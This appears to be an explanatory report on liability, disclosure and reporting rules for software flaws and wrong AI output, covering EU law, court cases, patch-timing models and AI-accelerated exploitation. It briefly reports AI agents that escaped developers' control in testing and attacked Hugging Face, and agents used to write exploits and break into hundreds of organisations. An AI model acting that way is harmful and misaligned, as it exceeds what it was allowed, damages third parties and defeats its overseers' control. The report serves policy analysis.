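A vendor could share the cost by giving a discount to customers who agree to patch promptly, since the vendor can verify whether they do. In a later model by August and colleagues, customers who let the vendor patch their systems automatically pay a different price from those who keep control of patching.

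The 2011 comparison is a limited guide to policy. Both forms of liability it considers compensate the software's users, so it has little bearing on people such as those in Equifax's files, who used none of the software involved. The standards it considers also require a regulator that can tell how secure a product is, which buyers find hard to do.

### What a liability law would have to settle

*Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr, 2024) reviewed 123 works on liability for insecure software, from 1967 to 2023. Writers disagreed throughout that period about the standard of care, and the question remains unsettled. Under negligence, a court asks whether the vendor took reasonable care when it developed the software. Under product liability, the court examines the software itself and asks, for example, whether a reasonable alternative design would have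 avoided the flaw. Of the 86 works that mentioned both approaches, only seven endorsed both.

If a law leaves the meaning of reasonable care to judges, vendors might wait years for enough cases to show what it requires. A safe harbour gives them an answer sooner, but it also gives them no legal reason to do more than its list demands. A list that is easy to audit may miss serious design flaws, but vendors can't be sure they have complied with one broad enough to include them. Some proposals add a list of worst practices that would make a vendor liable automatically. Writers on liability have paid little attention to checking software. Of the 123 works, 34 endorsed standards for secure development, but only one explicitly discussed auditing the code or hiring people to try to break into it.

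The least controversial question is whether open-source developers should be liable. Only nine works discussed it, and none argued that they should be. These developers are often volunteers who give their code away, and the threat of a lawsuit might stop them from contributing security fixes. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that most cloud servers used. At $100 an hour that is $3.3 million, far more than most volunteers could pay. Hamin and colleagues suggest requiring companies that build open-source code into their products to vet it and help maintain it.

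Deciding which faults should count is harder. Musser points out that almost all current proposals cover only vulnerabilities. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers across the world without any attacker. The NotPetya attack in 2017 began when Russian-backed hackers tampered with software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. Each incident cost about $10 billion. Most proposals would excuse CrowdStrike, which seems to have cut corners on testing, but could make Linkos liable, even though it almost certainly couldn't have stopped the hackers. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) may offer an exception, as it analyzes how its plan would have applied to CrowdStrike. Most errors in AI work also happen without an attacker, so a law limited to vulnerabilities would be a poor model for them.

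Musser would make vendors liable for all faults, but only to customers who have a contract with them or something close to one. He compares this to professional malpractice, where clients can already recover purely financial losses. This limit would protect vendors from ruinous claims by strangers, but it would exclude the third parties who have the least control over the risk.

That may still be enough to change behaviour. In the earlier AI example, letting the buyer recover its losses from the deployer would raise the deployer's share of the losses from 10% to 40%. The deployer would buy the $20 check at 22%. A government agency could enforce the law for everyone else. Eight of the works that Hamin and colleagues reviewed endorsed combining public enforcement with private lawsuits.

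### Would liability keep newcomers out?

Large vendors can absorb the costs of a liability law more easily than small ones. Suppose a safe harbour requires $300,000 of work a year. That is 30% of revenue for a vendor with $1 million in sales, but 0.03% for one with $1 billion. A large vendor can also survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up. Slower releases also have a downside, since customers sometimes gain from getting a product early, even with bugs.

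A vendor's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, which weakens the case for exempting small vendors or giving them lighter rules. A small company may supply a power station, and selling one licence can lead to hundreds of installations. Hamin and colleagues suggest that vendors to customers like power stations might be liable whatever their size.

Supporters of liability also argue that it is fair to punish vendors for insecure code even though secure code is difficult to write. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that this difficulty is a reason for liability, and that users are too careless about security to demand better software themselves. Schneier adds that vendors need not bear the whole loss, because courts already divide the blame for car accidents between drivers, manufacturers and others.

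The present system also favours large firms. Buyers who can't judge security tend to choose familiar vendors, so a newcomer gains little by being careful. If careless vendors had to pay for their mistakes, a careful newcomer would have an advantage over them.

The cash-machine case suggests that making companies liable for insecurity need not cost them much. British bankers predicted that an American-style refund rule would bring a flood of false claims, but in the United States these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Visa and Mastercard still had about 10,000 member banks there in the early 1990s, so the rule had not left the market to a few large banks. But software vendors face a larger risk, because a single fault can cost billions, while a disputed withdrawal can cost a bank only what a thief can take from one account. A cap on damages would make a vendor's risk more like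 a bank's.

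## Who pays when AI work is wrong, and does that make anyone check?

A customer who loses money because of wrong AI work can seek compensation under the contract. Someone without a contract can try to show that the firm was careless, although courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Europe is due to extend product liability to AI in December 2026, while the US government prefers to rely on existing law.

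### What Europe's new product law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product, and AI developers as manufacturers. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law, though a substantial update can turn one into a new product. Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

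A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. An outsider would find this very hard to prove about an AI system without the developer's records. Courts can therefore order the developer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If the case is still too complex to prove in the normal way, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

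The directive also removes several defences that have protected software vendors. A manufacturer remains liable when an attacker exploits a flaw in its product, and it can be liable for failing to supply a security update. It can't exclude its liability in the licence, and a notice that the AI system makes mistakes wouldn't be enough to avoid liability, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. Volunteers who give away open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is not.

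These rules will rarely help people who suffer from wrong AI work, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data not used for work. A claimant can recover the financial consequences of such damage, such as wages lost after an injury. Pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property), privacy violations and discrimination don't count by themselves. Companies and governments can't claim for their own losses. The table applies these limits to some examples.

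| What goes wrong | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A fault in an AI-controlled medical device injures a patient | Yes |
| An AI-written app destroys someone's family photos | Yes, if replacing or recovering them costs money |
| The same app destroys a firm's accounts | No |
| A security flaw exposes customers' records | Not by itself |
| A bank's AI-written routine overcharges interest | No |
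| An AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant | No |
| A consultant's report leads a government to the worse policy | No |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the work where the shortfall in checking is probably largest. Nor would it have helped the people in Equifax's files, unless the breach had caused them one of the listed kinds of damage. Other laws, such as data protection rules, may still give these people a claim.

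Wrong advice that leads to an injury is harder to classify. The directive does not count information as a product, so it excludes the content of an e-book. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer could argue that the harm came from information. The patient could reply that the software was defective, and courts will have to decide between the two arguments.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

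A second law, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have dealt with claims based on carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. Courts could also have presumed that a firm's fault caused the harm unless the firm showed otherwise.

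Making fault easier to prove can lead deployers to check more. In the earlier example, a deployer that expected to pay for only one error in ten skipped the $20 check. If a presumption of fault raised that to three in ten, above the 22% break-even point, the deployer would buy the check. However, the draft mainly concerned proof and left national law to decide which losses counted, so it would not have removed the limits on claims for purely financial harm.

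The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's explanation that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. In December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

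Some lawmakers want to go further than the withdrawn draft. A July 2025 study for Parliament found that neither directive adequately covered high-risk AI and recommended strict liability for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Interest revived after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and one Green member wanted it to also cover AI testing and development. The centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in its AI Act, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

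Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. A fine can still lead a firm to check its AI output, because the firm loses the money whoever receives it. But victims who expect compensation have a reason to look for errors and report them, which makes the firm more likely to pay.

### Why Google could not leave the checking to users

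In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, described a German publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions. None of the cited sources made that link, and the first did not mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyer complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. In a judgment dated 28 May, a Munich court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

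German courts had usually required search engines to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the summaries differently because Google's system had written them in its own words and added claims that appeared nowhere else. The publisher couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the accusations. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

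Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the summary read as a complete answer, with no indication that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. Google was not excused for publishing a falsehood just because readers could find out the truth. And if users had to verify every summary, the feature would be much less useful.

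Another reason not to rely on users is that they lose almost nothing when a summary falsely accuses a publisher, so they have little economic incentive to check it. The court pointed out that Google, by contrast, could have compared the summary with its sources. Google told The Decoder that its summaries are meant to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but in this case they did not.

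The ruling may have less effect on checking than the headlines suggested. It is preliminary, Google can appeal, and the order does not compensate the publisher for lost business. The court also did not decide whether Google has to act before anyone complains. If Google can wait for complaints, the ruling will mainly make it handle them faster.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high if many searches produce no summary. But even a tenth as many would be far too many for people to check, so Google would have to automate the checking.

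Schneier argues that a company should be liable for its AI as it is for its employees, because otherwise it could escape liability by replacing people with AI. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, claimed that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost the case in 2024. Although the passenger's loss was purely financial, he had an easier claim than a stranger would have had because he was the airline's customer.

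### The United States relies on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. In October 2026 the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that some legal experts doubt current law is strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user who gave the instructions.

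Even if courts work out over the next few years how careful AI developers need to be, the economic loss rule in existing law could still leave a third party with no claim for money they lost because of a wrong report.

State attorneys general can sue before any victim does. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

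California followed on 16 November with a suit over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

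California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, too little to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. If it found that OpenAI had deceived a million users and counted each as a violation by both, the penalty would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order to monitor its agents would directly require checking. But the harm in this case came from a test, so a ruling might not settle who pays when a customer relies on AI work that is wrong.

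### How contracts move the loss

Professional AI work usually involves one contract between the developer and the deployer and another between the deployer and its client. Each can shift the loss from an error to someone else. In its standard terms of use from December 2024, for example, OpenAI told users to evaluate the accuracy of output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. It also limited its liability to the larger of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. If a user who paid $20 a month lost $100,000 because of a wrong answer, OpenAI would owe at most $240, or about 0.2% of the loss.

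Business contracts may also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain claims against the other party. Several large developers have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. Those promises don't help a deployer whose report contains errors but infringes no copyright. Banks also use contracts to shift AI losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses an AI agent causes with the client.

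A contract clause that requires the customer to review the output makes sense when the customer is good at reviewing it. A lawyer can check a cited case more easily than the developer can, and knows what point it has to support in the brief. A shopkeeper who asks for a website can't review the code, so the same clause only moves the loss to him. It may also make the developer less interested in complaints, much as British banks learned little about faults in their cash machines while customers bore the losses.

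A well-informed client can use a contract to make its supplier check more. By the earlier estimate, looking up the references in Deloitte's report would have cost about $5,000. If the contract had promised a refund of the whole $290,000 fee for any invented reference, that check would have been worthwhile for Deloitte if there was at least a 1.7% chance that an invented reference would be discovered.

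A contract can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it, and the German publisher had not agreed to check Google's summaries for errors. The European Union also bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person, but only for losses its directive covers. For purely financial losses, the parties to a contract can largely decide who pays, and an outsider often has no claim.

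### Lawyers as a test

Lawyers already answer personally for what they file. Courts can punish them, clients can sue them for malpractice, and they can lose their licences. Even so, Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material grew by about five cases a day in the five months to 10 October 2026, a 56% increase that brought it to 2,184 cases.

The penalties may still have an effect despite the increase. Many entries concern people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose. More people are also using AI to write filings, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented citations. American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. The database's entries are few by comparison, which could be because nearly all lawyers check their citations or because most false ones go unnoticed. The database does show that personal liability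 and years of embarrassing headlines have not eliminated an error that a lawyer can catch by looking up a case.

Sanctions range from a warning to removal from the case, and fines are often a few thousand dollars. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. The Delaware lawyer paid $2,500 in 2026. In *Johnson v. Dunn* in 2025, an Alabama judge removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many such cases.

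Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours and costs $600. If 10% of AI-assisted briefs contain a false citation and courts catch half of them, a $2,500 fine costs the lawyer an average of $125 per unchecked brief. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip the check. If getting caught also cost $20,000 in lost clients and reputation, the average would rise to $1,125, which is more than the cost of checking.

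The lawyer also has to know the risk. A lawyer who trusts the AI tool and believes that only 0.5% of briefs contain a false citation expects to lose $56 by not checking. The total cost of getting caught would have to exceed $240,000 to persuade that lawyer to check. It would be cheaper to correct the belief, or to require someone to certify that they have read every cited case.

Overtrust plausibly explains many of these cases, because the lawyers risked their reputations to save a few hours. In the Delaware case, the lawyer's misplaced trust in the colleagues who were meant to check his citations may have mattered as much as trust in AI. A larger fine might have made him supervise them more closely, but only if he had thought an error was likely.

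### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The developer is best placed to prevent faults that recur across many customers, and the deployer to catch errors that depend on the particular job. For example, a developer could build a feature once that looks up every citation in a legal database, but someone who knows the client's case still has to judge whether the cited decision supports the argument.

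Suppose law firms use an AI tool to write a million briefs a year. Without precautions, 2% contain a false citation, and each faulty brief costs $5,000 in total. The developer could spend $2 million a year on a lookup feature that prevents three-quarters of these errors. The firms could also check each brief for $20 and catch 90% of the remaining errors.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
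|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Firms check | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Developer adds the lookup | $2 million | $25 million | $27 million |
| Both | $22 million | $2.5 million | $24.5 million |

Taking both precautions is best, but no split of the loss between the developer and the firms will lead them to take both. Once the tool has the lookup feature, a $20 check prevents only $22.50 of loss, so a firm needs to bear at least 89% of the loss to buy it. If the firms check, the lookup prevents another $7.5 million of losses, so the developer needs to bear at least 27% to pay for it, which brings the total to 116%.

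A negligence rule can solve this problem by making a party that skipped a reasonable precaution pay the whole loss, as long as the other party took care. Both then have a reason to take precautions, and the victims bear the remaining $2.5 million. But the court has to know which precautions were reasonable. It can easily judge whether someone should have read a cited case, but it would find a developer's training methods much harder to assess.

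The liable party must also be able to pay. An uninsured lawyer with $50,000 who causes a $5 million loss can pay at most 1% of it, whatever the law requires. The European Union deals with this by letting an injured person recover the full amount from any company liable for the damage. This helps the victim, but if the companies divide the bill, each may still have too little reason to prevent the error. If the deployer used a free model from volunteers, the deployer may be the only party worth suing.

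If deployers can pay for the losses that errors cause, the developer may not need to be liable as well. In the example, law firms that bear the full loss and check every brief would pay up to $7.50 more per brief for a tool with the lookup feature, which costs the developer $2 per brief to provide. But they will pay more only if they can find out which tools invent fewer citations.

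## Does making faults public get them fixed?

Buyers can favour careful suppliers only if they know which ones make mistakes. Publishing faults gives buyers that information, and may also get the faults fixed sooner, because vendors have to answer customers who have read about them. Software is a good place to test whether publication speeds up fixes, because records often show when the vendor learned of a flaw, when the public did and when the patch came out.

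### How disclosure hurries a vendor

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, consider a vendor that has just learned of a flaw and must decide how many days, τ, to take over the patch. It picks the τ that minimises

C(τ) + λL(τ)

C(τ) is the cost of producing the patch, which falls if the vendor takes longer. L(τ) is the loss to customers, which grows while they wait, and λ is again the vendor's share of that loss. Disclosure attracts attackers, so each day without a patch costs customers more, and the vendor chooses an earlier date.

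Suppose a patch costs $1 million divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a 10-day patch costs $100,000 and a 100-day patch costs $10,000. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $4,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a tenth of these losses. The vendor then minimizes its total cost by taking 100 days to patch a secret flaw and 50 days to patch a public one.

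With these cost curves, disclosure halves the wait at any value of λ above zero. So if real vendors respond to disclosure, they must bear some of the loss, but we can't tell how much from their response.

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. Because one vulnerability often affects several vendors' products, they had 1,429 vendor-vulnerability pairs to study. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a missing patch at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1.7% to 4.3% would cut the average time to a patch from about 59 days to about 23. They estimate that instant disclosure brought the patch about 35 days earlier.

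The flaws made public weren't chosen at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. If people tended to publish when they knew a patch was close, disclosure would look more effective than it was. If they published because the vendor was ignoring them, it would look less effective than it was.

### A reanalysis with a mistake in it

The researchers shared their data, and a blogger reanalysed them in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than flaws only they knew about. The blogger suggests this is because people tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and year, the blogger concludes that vendors take 35% longer to patch private flaws, which would support the original paper.

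That conclusion gets the result backwards. The blog's model estimates the chance of a patch at each moment, and that chance was 35% higher for private flaws. A higher chance means a shorter wait, so the reanalysis contradicts the paper. For example, if a public flaw has a 1% chance of a patch each day and a private one has 1.35%, the average waits are 100 and 74 days.

The blog's model is too weak to overturn the paper's finding that disclosure speeds up patches. The model counts 2,081 patches, although the paper has only 1,429 pairs and each needs only one patch. The blogger split the record of any flaw that began as private and later became public, and may have counted both parts as ending in a patch. That would count patches that came only after disclosure as evidence for secrecy. The result is also unstable. For a flaw of average severity, the model's coefficients imply that private flaws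 had nearly three times the chance of a patch that public ones had in the earliest data, but only 0.7 times the chance in 2003. The blogger calls the model's quality "very poor".

### A deadline can work better than publication

Disclosure can lead to an earlier patch and still leave customers worse off. The table continues the example above, assuming every customer installs the patch as soon as it is released.

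| When the finder publishes the flaw | Day the patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| At once | 50 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| After 30 days, with or without a patch | 50 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| After 50 days, with or without a patch | 50 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Publishing a flaw immediately halves the wait for a patch but doubles customers' losses, because attackers have 50 days to exploit the flaw before the patch arrives. Threatening to publish after 50 days gets the patch just as soon without helping attackers. The vendor would rather take longer, but each day past the deadline would cost it $400 instead of $100. If the deadline is too short to be worth meeting, the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready. With a 30-day deadline, attackers have 20 days to exploit it.

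Real vendors behave much like this. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, gives vendors 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's use in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories and found that the median time to a patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that covers only six weeks and 28 flaws. Some evidence suggests that much shorter deadlines fail. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, thought that 45 or 60 days might not be practical.

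Deadlines work less well when maintainers lack the time to meet them. According to *SoK*, by November 2026 developers had fixed only 24% of the 2,118 flaws reported through a program called Patch the Planet.

Publishing working attack code before a patch exists seems to be a bad idea. Kenna Security, which sells software for prioritising flaws, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that early publication did not make companies hurry to fix the problem. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that it gave attackers an average advantage of 47 days. These findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast vendors write patches, not how fast their customers install them. Because the Kenna sample includes only flaws that attackers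 used, it probably overstates the danger of publishing attack code for a typical flaw.

### AI and the time left to install a patch

Attackers may now need very little information to exploit a flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could work out an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that a rumour seems to be enough. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw under embargo, so that only a few people know about it while they prepare the patch. Madhavapeddy argues that these projects must now patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

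*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August, when one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. Two flaws in the program had become public four days earlier. The agents took less than four hours to write the attacks and break into the first victim. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. A school that reasonably spent two weeks testing the patch before installing it would have been too late to prevent a break-in.

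Ezra and Zhang wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, and one attack doesn't establish a trend. *SoK* found no clear shortening of the time from disclosure to attack. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median gap between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But those figures stop in mid-July, before the attack on the print software. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) gives that figure for the third quarter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

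The safe interval was therefore already short for the flaws attackers wanted. AI may matter more because it lets one person attack hundreds of organisations within that interval. Few organisations can patch in time. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median time to patch of 87 days for known exploited flaws.

### Telling the victims of a breach

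In the early 2000s, American states began passing breach notification laws, which require a firm to tell people when it has lost their personal data. Because the states acted at different times, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare identity theft before and after each law, using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

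That is a benefit, but a small one for a law meant to embarrass firms into better security. It may come from people freezing their credit or watching their accounts after they receive a notice, rather than from better security. But a notice may also prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, in which case the true reduction was larger than the measured one.

### When a public list comes with a deadline

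CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities lets us compare the effect of making a fault public with the effect of requiring a fix. Anyone can read the list, but *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA order that created it, requires only federal agencies to fix the vulnerabilities on it.

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations and found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did. The difference was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline but made them report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

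Both groups could see the same list, so publicity can't explain the gap. The deadline is a plausible explanation, but Edwards has no figures from before the order, and agencies may always have been quicker. The scans also cover only about a fifth of the listed flaws. Similarly, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure.

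The list's effect is less clear where organisations have no obligation to fix the flaws on it. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. But attackers were already using the listed flaws, so organisations had reason to fix them quickly even without the list. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order with one that sets deadlines by risk. The risk depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to deal with the most serious flaws, two weeks for many others and up to two months for the least serious (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). CISA has already used a short deadline for the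 PHP flaws that caused a scramble in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until Thursday to address them, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

Agencies missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws in Edwards's data. The three-day deadline is less ambitious than this makes it sound, because an agency can comply by disabling the system or taking it off the internet. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory for some private suppliers by 7 December.

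### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must provide more detail within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

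The main security duties start on 11 December 2027. Products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must handle flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 billion in annual worldwide sales could pay up to €50 million.

Unlike liability under the EU's product liability directive, these fines don't depend on what kind of loss the victims suffered, so a manufacturer can be fined over a flaw that cost its customers only money. The early warnings go to the authorities, which puts pressure on the manufacturer without revealing the flaw to attackers. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so there is no good evidence yet on whether it speeds up repairs.

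### Which AI errors must someone report?

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the US AI task force demanded immediate disclosure. Eastland describes the demand as covering security incidents, but the statement doesn't define an incident. If the term included every wrong answer, Google would have to report thousands of its search summaries every second, by Schneier's estimate, and nobody could read all the reports.

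Other reporting duties explicitly set a high threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act uses the same definition for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Illegal discrimination by a screening system could meet that definition, but misreading a good candidate's application probably would not.

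California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. An AI-generated report with invented references is far too minor to count.

These rules also mostly apply to developers, but the deployer usually decides whether to check a particular piece of work. Some professions have their own rules. American lawyers, for example, must correct a false statement of law they have made to a court, but only once they know it is false. A consulting firm that finds invented references in one client's report has no general duty to tell its other clients.

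### A public list for work made afresh each time

Disclosing an ordinary AI error is safer than disclosing a software flaw. Nobody can use a false footnote in Deloitte's report to attack the Australian government, for example. Most errors can therefore be made public without an embargo. The exceptions are weaknesses that people can exploit, such as a phrase that reliably gets a false insurance claim past an AI system.

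For the same reason, disclosure may speed up the repair less. In the model by Arora and colleagues, disclosure works by raising customers' losses, L. Revealing that a figure in a report is wrong doesn't attract attackers, so disclosure would have to raise λ instead, through embarrassment, refunds or lost clients. In the patch example, λ would have to rise from 10% to 40% to halve the wait.

Software flaws are also easier to list than errors in AI output. An entry in the CVE catalogue identifies the affected product and versions, so anyone running one of them can tell that they have the flaw. The nearest equivalent for AI work is Charlotin's database of AI-invented material in court filings, but an entry about one brief is little help in judging whether the next one is wrong.

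A more useful list would describe the kinds of task that a particular model often gets wrong. Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, where each error costs $5,000 and a $20 check catches 90% of errors. Suppose half of the errors occur in just 40 outputs that share some feature, such as loan contracts with a variable interest rate. Checking one of those 40 prevents an average loss of $1,125, so a deployer would do it even if it bore only 2% of the loss. Without the list, it would have to bear about 22% of the loss for checking any output to be worthwhile.

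A list of the riskiest outputs helps most where deployers have little at stake. A deployer that bears 10% of the loss would go from checking nothing to checking the 40 riskiest outputs, which would cut the total cost to society, including the checks, from $100,000 to $55,800. But the list can do harm where deployers were already careful, because it makes the other 960 outputs look safer, and a deployer would check those only if it bore at least 43% of the loss. One that bears 30% would go from checking everything to checking only the 40, which would raise the total cost from $30,000 to $55,800.

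Someone would also have to keep the list up to date, since developers replace their models often. Deployers would need to record which model produced which work, so that they could go back to affected clients when a new pattern of mistakes appeared. Few deployers would volunteer their own mistakes, so many entries would have to come from outsiders such as opposing lawyers. When an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, no outsider is in a position to spot the mistake, so there will be nothing to publish unless someone tests the system.

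## Can certifiers, auditors and insurers vouch for AI work?

A public list of mistakes helps buyers only after somebody has found them. A third party could instead examine the work, or the way the deployer produces it, and tell buyers in advance whether to trust it. Governments and companies have tried this with secure computer products and websites, and the results depended heavily on who paid the third party.

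### Who evaluates secure products

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published a standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The government evaluated products itself because it relied on them. The scheme had faults, but Anderson counts this as a virtue because a lenient evaluation would have hurt the government itself.

Under ITSEC, the European equivalent, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. The Common Criteria, the international standard that later replaced both, kept this arrangement. A vendor could therefore look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest.

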